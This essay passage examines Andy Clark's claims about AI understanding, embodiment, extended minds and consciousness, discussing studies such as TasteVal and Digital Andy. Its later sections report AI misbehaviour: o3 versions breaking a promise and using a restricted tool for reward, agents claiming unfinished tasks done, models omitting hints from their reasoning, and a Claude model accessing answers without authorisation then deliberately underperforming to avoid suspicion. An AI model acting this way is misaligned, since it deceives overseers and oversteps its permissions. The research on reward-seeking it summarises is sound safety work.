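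Agents can also design new experiments and learn from the results, which Clark's reader of old experiments could not do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate AI agent programmed and ran it, and the model read the report before designing the next one. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on a single graphics chip or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits and with the same programming agent.

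They scored each model by dividing the computing time of the best expert attempt by the time the model needed to match it, so a model that took 20 hours to match a 40-hour attempt would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). No solutions to the problems existed online, so it could not have found the answers in the fossil trail.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so a model might do worse in research where finding out whether an idea is right takes years. The experiments also took place entirely on computers, but computers are part of the world, and the model intervened on them to test and improve its ideas, which Clark said AI systems could not do.

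Other work supports Clark's view that acting helps to find causes. In *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026), an LLM had to work out which factors in an environment caused a change. It never needed more than 6 queries when it could switch the factors on and off itself, while it sometimes needed 15 or 16 when it could only watch. But the factors it watched changed at random, so it did not face a problem like that of the cat and the furniture. The experiment shows that acting is faster, but not that a passive observer would mistake correlations for causes.

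Models still learn differently in training and in use. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. While an agent is working, its weights stay the same, and feedback mostly reaches it as text. Clark will remember what happened with the cat, but an agent that starts a new task can lose what it discovered in an earlier one unless its software saves a note.

Developers can make such lessons last by training the model on records of its own actions. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a reward more likely in future. A model trained this way has learned partly by acting and receiving the results, so it is not passive in the sense that Clark and his co-authors meant. Their contrast still partly holds, because a long passive phase usually comes first and people usually choose the tasks.

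This doesn't settle Clark's deeper claim that action anchors understanding. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets the kind of feedback on the word "delete" that Clark thought was missing. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether such feedback changes how a model represents the meanings of words. One could compare a model before and after it trained on its own actions. If its grasp of words like "delete" hardly changed, that would count against Clark, though he could reply that the training was too brief or came too late.

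### A body to keep alive

In the TIME essay, Clark says that predictions about the body matter in a special way. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file may fail at its task, but it won't go hungry. Kiverstein and colleagues explain why bodily predictions might be important for meaning. Anything an agent knows could be relevant to what it should do next, but it can't check everything. They argue that organisms escape this problem because they have to keep themselves alive, so their needs make some things good or bad for them. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poisons, and the food is good for it whether or not anyone judges it to be.

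This argument makes two claims, one about finding what is relevant and one about having values of one's own. Recent AI systems have weakened the first. A researcher has to pick a few worthwhile experiments from a practically endless number, and in *TasteVal* a model without a body did this more efficiently than the experts.

The claim about values has held up better. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and decided what counted as success. The model had to ration its computing time, which is slightly like anticipating hunger, but running out of time only ended the experiment.

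It is less clear that understanding requires values of one's own. A vet can know what a cat needs without having the same needs. Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that vets know what it is to need something only because they have needs too. Vets may learn it that way, but that doesn't show that it can't be learned another way.

Kiverstein and colleagues also don't think an artificial agent must have a metabolism. They discuss robots whose patterns of sensing and acting would sustain themselves, somewhat as habits do, and so give the robots something of their own to preserve. Clark imagines AI systems that protect their hardware and secure their own power. Present systems lack such needs, but his argument doesn't imply that they always will.

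### Culture and self-knowledge

Of the things Clark thinks language models lack, shared culture is the hardest to judge, because LLMs start with an enormous record of human culture. In *TasteVal*, one AI system designed the experiments, another ran them and others checked their messages, but people designed this division of labour and wrote the rules. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston would like AI systems to learn with people, as footballers learn to pass with teammates who are ready to receive the ball. In 2025 they described this approach as largely unexplored.

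Van Duijn and colleagues say the evidence on models' self-knowledge is mixed. Models can often estimate which multiple-choice questions they will get right, but they usually overstate their confidence when they put it into words. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some access to its own workings. In another, models used hints that researchers had planted in the questions, but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

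People also confidently give false reasons for their choices, so unreliable self-knowledge can't be what separates them from LLMs. But Clark's "knowing knowers" also act on their doubts by checking, as well as having beliefs about their beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues find LLMs weakest at this, since a model may register that an answer is uncertain and carry on without checking. Some agents have reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Developers can add a step that makes an agent check its work, but then the habit of checking belongs to the whole system rather than to the LLM.

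### Does consciousness depend on life?

Clark sets consciousness aside in the TIME essay because he thinks questions about it are too hard to answer for now. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, also at the University of Sussex, draws a much stronger conclusion from the body's role in prediction. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

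Seth starts from the idea that people experience their brain's best guesses about the causes of its signals. On this view, moods and emotions depend on guesses about the state of the body, which serve mainly to keep the body alive. Every living cell, including every neuron, also works to stay alive and continually rebuilds itself out of new material, which computers don't do. Seth therefore doubts that one can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. A computer might simulate all of a brain's predictions without being conscious, just as nothing gets wet in a computer that simulates a rainstorm.

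An AI system that protected its hardware and secured its own power might close the bodily gap that Clark describes. It would not satisfy Seth unless it was also alive in roughly the way cells are, although he allows that life need not be based on carbon. He has no similar objection to the abilities of present agents, because he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and accepts that computers can have at least some forms of intelligence. Seth's later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), again presents consciousness as more likely a property of life than of computation.

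Many of Seth's opponents are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. They imagine a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do exactly the same job, and ask when the person would stop being conscious. Seth can reply that silicon parts might not be able to do the same job. For instance, some of a neuron's activity may help clear harmful chemicals from the cell, and a silicon part would have no such chemicals to clear.

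That is a reason to doubt the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that consciousness needs life. Human feelings may well depend on regulating a living body, but a very different system might still have experiences of another kind. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view of consciousness but thinks that basing it on predictive processing, as Seth does, is "probably a wrong turn".

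## Could an AI extend its own mind, and would it think like us?

Extended minds need not be human. On the Mindscape Podcast, Clark said that when an orangutan constantly uses a stick to test the depth of rivers, the stick can count as part of its thinking. An AI system might also extend itself if it relied on an outside store of information as Otto relies on his notebook. Smart, Clark and a third author built a system with such a store and asked whether it qualified as an extended mind.

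### Digital Andy

Smart and colleagues named the system Digital Andy, and it answers questions as if it were Clark. They used retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model, GPT-3.5, passages from a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, 979,769 words in all. This left the model's weights unchanged, whereas another group had already imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett by changing an LLM's weights through further training on his writings.

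To build the store, they split the publications into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. A second model turned each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, that model converts it the same way, and a program finds the 20 nearest paragraphs or the 5 nearest sections. The distance between two lists is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.02 from a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and 1.28 from one at (0.1, 0.9), so the program would pick the first. The program then sends GPT-3.5 the question and the passages, with instructions to use the passages and to answer as Andy Clark.

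Smart and colleagues asked the model 20 questions, once each in four conditions, two with the store and two without. They judged the answers themselves, informally. The table shows the results for one of the 20 questions and for an extra question about Clark's cat, Lolo.

| What GPT-3.5 received | "Who is Otto?" | The question about Lolo |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, and instructions to answer as Clark | Correct | Correct |
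| Sections, and instructions to answer as Clark | Correct | Did not know Clark had a cat |
| Only instructions to answer as Clark | Correct | Did not know Clark had a cat |
| Only a standard instruction to be helpful | Explained that Otto is a Germanic name | Did not know Clark had a cat |

The search through the sections missed Lolo because a brief mention of a cat hardly affects the numbers for a long passage.

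### The redundancy problem

The results in the third row surprised Smart and colleagues. Without access to the store, the model could still identify Otto when they told it to answer as Clark. It could also explain "wideware", one of Clark's terms, though with only the standard instruction it had replied that it didn't know the term. The model had presumably learned about Clark's work in training, so much of Digital Andy's store may repeat what it had already learned, unlike Otto's notebook, which holds what his memory doesn't.

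They answer by imagining that Inga has a notebook too, and looks up the museum's address in it even though she could have remembered it. The entry guides her just as it guides Otto, so it doesn't seem to matter that she could have done without it. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper might have managed it in their head, but that doesn't show that the paper played no part in their thinking. They also asked Digital Andy and got the same answer, though they admit it was drawing on the same literature they were.

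This answer works only if the model uses the passages. If Inga read the address and then ignored it, the notebook would contribute nothing. Smart and colleagues point to a question about the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle of why a brain that tries to avoid prediction errors doesn't keep its owner in a dark room. Without the store, the model failed to connect the problem with predictive processing. The question about Lolo is clearer evidence, because the model got it right only when the search supplied the right paragraph. So the store was essential for some questions and redundant for others, though it would have been less redundant if Smart and colleagues had chosen a less famous philosopher.

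### The agency problem

Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but GPT-3.5 never looked anything up. A separate program, the Digital Andy App, received each question, searched the store, wrote the prompt and displayed the answer. Smart and colleagues ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended machinery when the model could equally count as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. According to a footnote, the authors disagree about how important this problem is and the views given are those of the lead author, Paul Smart, so the conclusion may not be Clark's.

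A good reason to disagree with it is that human memories often arrive unasked, as when a smell brings back a childhood kitchen. By the parity principle, a passage shouldn't be disqualified merely because it arrives unrequested. Smart could reply that the person's own brain supplies the memory, while the app that supplies the passage is not part of the model.

But that reply depends on knowing where the AI system ends. With people, the two sides can start their argument from the skin, but software has no similar boundary. Smart and colleagues first use the name "Digital Andy" for the model together with the retrieved passages, and later for the model alone. The agency problem arises only on the second usage, because on the first the passages are already part of the system and so don't extend it.

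### Models that look things up themselves

Smart and colleagues argue that models which choose when to search avoid the agency problem. In active retrieval, a model begins an answer and searches for more information if it gave its own words a low probability. This also reduces the redundancy problem, because the model searches only when its own knowledge is likely to fall short. Other models can use tools, such as the mathematics software Mathematica, which might help them avoid arithmetic mistakes. GPT-3, for example, could solve x + 4 = 10 but answered 50,000 when asked to solve x + 40,000 = 100,000. Later versions of ChatGPT did not repeat the mistake, but models can still benefit from using calculators for hard sums, as people do.

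AI agents now routinely use search and other tools. An agent that saves notes about a project and reads them when it resumes is much more like Otto than Digital Andy was. It writes the notes itself, opens them when they are relevant, and finds things in them that it never learned in training. Much like Otto, it may have no other way to keep what it has discovered.

In 2023, Clark told the Mindscape Podcast that people think better by putting their ideas out into the world and then poking and prodding them, a strategy that disembodied AI had no use for. For example, an engineer might build a scale model of a train engine and notice possibilities they would have missed by only imagining it. Clark blamed the designers of AI systems for this lack, and they have since done much to remedy it. An agent that writes a trial program, runs it and revises its plan uses the same strategy.

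Smart and colleagues suggest that anyone who doubts that an AI has a mind to extend can speak of extended computation instead. Clark used similar language in *The Experience Machine* to describe neural networks that found routes on the London Underground by consulting a stored map. The claim that an AI extends its computation is safer but much weaker, since ordinary computer programs have always read from outside files.

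### You are what you eat

Well before ChatGPT existed, Clark (2015) argued in *You Are What You Eat*, a short essay for the website Edge, against the common view that learning machines would be alien intelligences. A machine with general intelligence would need general knowledge, and the largest source is the record people leave online. To find the patterns in that record, the machine would need many of the concepts of the people who made it. Engineers might not know in detail what the machine had learned, but that would make it opaque rather than alien.

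Clark therefore suspected that the more such machines learned, the more they would think in "recognizably human" ways. They might apply emotional and ethical labels roughly as people do. But he thought a machine with access to so many people's records might differ from us by modeling humanity less as individuals and more as one complex system. He thought the machines were more likely to become Super Mario fanatics than supervillains, and called his diagnosis "tentative and at least a little playful".

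Clark was right about where the knowledge would come from, and LLMs learned human concepts from that source well enough for GPT-3.5 to explain the Otto thought experiment in his voice. But this is only weak evidence about how a model thinks, because the same model could presumably have impersonated one of Clark's critics.

Two learners can also predict the same data in different ways. The Manhattan taxi model, for example, made its predictions with a street map that no driver would recognise. GPT-3's mistake with the equations suggests a similar difference, since a person who could solve the first would probably see that the second is the same problem with bigger numbers. Training on human records is therefore better evidence that a system has human-like concepts than that it thinks like a human, and it doesn't show what the system will try to achieve.

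### What reinforcement learning adds

After learning from text, LLMs go through reinforcement learning, where the reward often comes from an automated grader that scores their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this teaches models to do what they believe the grader rewards, even when their developers or users want something else, a behavior they call reward-seeking. In their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number but a stray block of text suggests that a grader rewards even ones.

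Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on many invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. The documents covered the leadership as well because a model that read only about the grader might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing.

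In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its programming task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's effect therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

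This matters for Clark's prediction because the early and late versions of the model learned the same things about the grader from the invented documents, but reinforcement learning changed how much those beliefs affected what the model did. The comparison of training data to food leaves out the influence of reinforcement learning.

One limitation of the study is that the versions of o3 had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. To check their method, they trained three other models to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

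Clark could say that pleasing a grader is familiar human behaviour. Students do it when they learn how to pass an exam without learning the subject. Højmark and colleagues also mention a case reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", a trick that teachers would recognise. So Clark seems to have been right that AI systems would misbehave in familiar ways, even though what they learn to pursue does not come only from human records.

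### Respect and freedom

Clark concluded from this familiarity that if AI systems turned on us, they would do so in ways "hopefully avoidable by the usual steps of extending due respect and freedom".

This is the weakest part of the essay. People have human motives, and they still rob and betray one another, including those who have treated them well. Respect and freedom may satisfy someone who resents the lack of them, but they do much less to curb greed or ambition. We rely on laws and police to restrain those, and on the fact that no one person is stronger than everyone else combined. A very capable AI system that could copy itself might not be limited in that way.

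Giving a model more freedom is an especially poor remedy for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to what its developers intended. The model may also do well on safety tests because it seeks high scores, as it did in training. Reward-seeking may resemble cheating by pupils, but that resemblance doesn't help developers identify which models would misbehave when unsupervised.

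Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* keeps something of Clark's idea. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, suggests that developers satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when this takes few resources. The system would then have less to gain by disempowering its developers and more reason to reveal what it wanted. But the developers would stop satisfying those preferences if they noticed the system acting dangerously. This makes the arrangement more like a wage than freedom, and it depends on the developers noticing the dangerous behaviour.

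Clark doesn't seem to have publicly revisited the question of whether AI systems might turn against people. The worries he has voiced more recently, such as unoriginal writing and reliance on services that could fail, are about how people use AI.

### Did Clark change his mind?

In 2015, Clark also questioned whether an AI would need a human-style body to reach human-style understanding. He thought an AI without one might come to understand and appreciate soccer and baseball as much as anyone does. But in 2023 he said on the Mindscape Podcast that disembodied AI tools would never achieve "what I would call true understanding". He also changed how he described the "fossil trails" that people leave online. In 2015 he considered them rich material for AI, but in his 2024 essay for TIME he described the "verbal fossil trail" as a poor substitute for acting in the world.

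Clark was largely answering a different question. In 2015 he asked whether an AI's concepts would be familiar or alien, and later he asked whether an AI with familiar concepts would really understand them. By his later standard, an LLM could share our concept of a cat and still not understand cats. He also expected the machines he imagined in 2015 to have various ways of interacting with the physical world, and doubted only that they would need to stand, sit and jump as we do. His later emphasis on action doesn't require a human body either.

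But he changed his view of how much an AI can learn from text. In 2015 he expected an AI to get most of its knowledge from human records and supplement it through interaction. In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, an Edge talk, Clark (2019) complained that a debate about superintelligence between Dennett and Chalmers had left out action. He preferred to give an AI the general goal of minimising expected prediction error as it acted in the world, rather than train it for one purpose, such as winning at Go.

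On the Mindscape Podcast, Clark said that an LLM was the wrong starting point for an artificial colleague, which should first learn the basics of causation, as children do. He also allowed that putting an LLM in a good enough robot might be like giving a baby "a super head start", and called this an empirical question. Today's agents also began with text, though they aren't robots. Their success at designing experiments suggests that the head start is real, at least for work on computers.

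### Would it be conscious?

In his 2019 talk, Clark also said that an artificial system without interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, could perceive the world and act in it. But it would lack "one important dimension" of being a conscious human. He cited the psychologist William James, who thought that fear of a bear has a lot to do with feeling one's heart race.

In 2015, Clark had already wondered whether emotions depend on gut feelings, and answered that those feelings had left traces in human records too. The two remarks are compatible, because an AI could learn from the records how frightened people behave, and perhaps behave that way itself, without feeling afraid. If frightened people are dangerous, that behavior would be enough to make the AI dangerous too.

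Clark also called his view of consciousness illusionist in some ways. He thinks that perceiving a structured world, sensing one's own body and picturing oneself in the future are all real parts of consciousness. He doesn't believe in qualia, the private feels, such as the redness of a sunset, that are supposed to remain once everything else about experience has been explained. He thinks we should explain why people believe in qualia, and that a robot might come to be puzzled about its own experience in the same way. Chalmers would object that the robot might have no experiences at all.

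If Clark is right, an AI could have some of the real parts of consciousness and lack others, and there would be no further fact about whether it was truly conscious. But in the TIME essay, Clark set the question aside.
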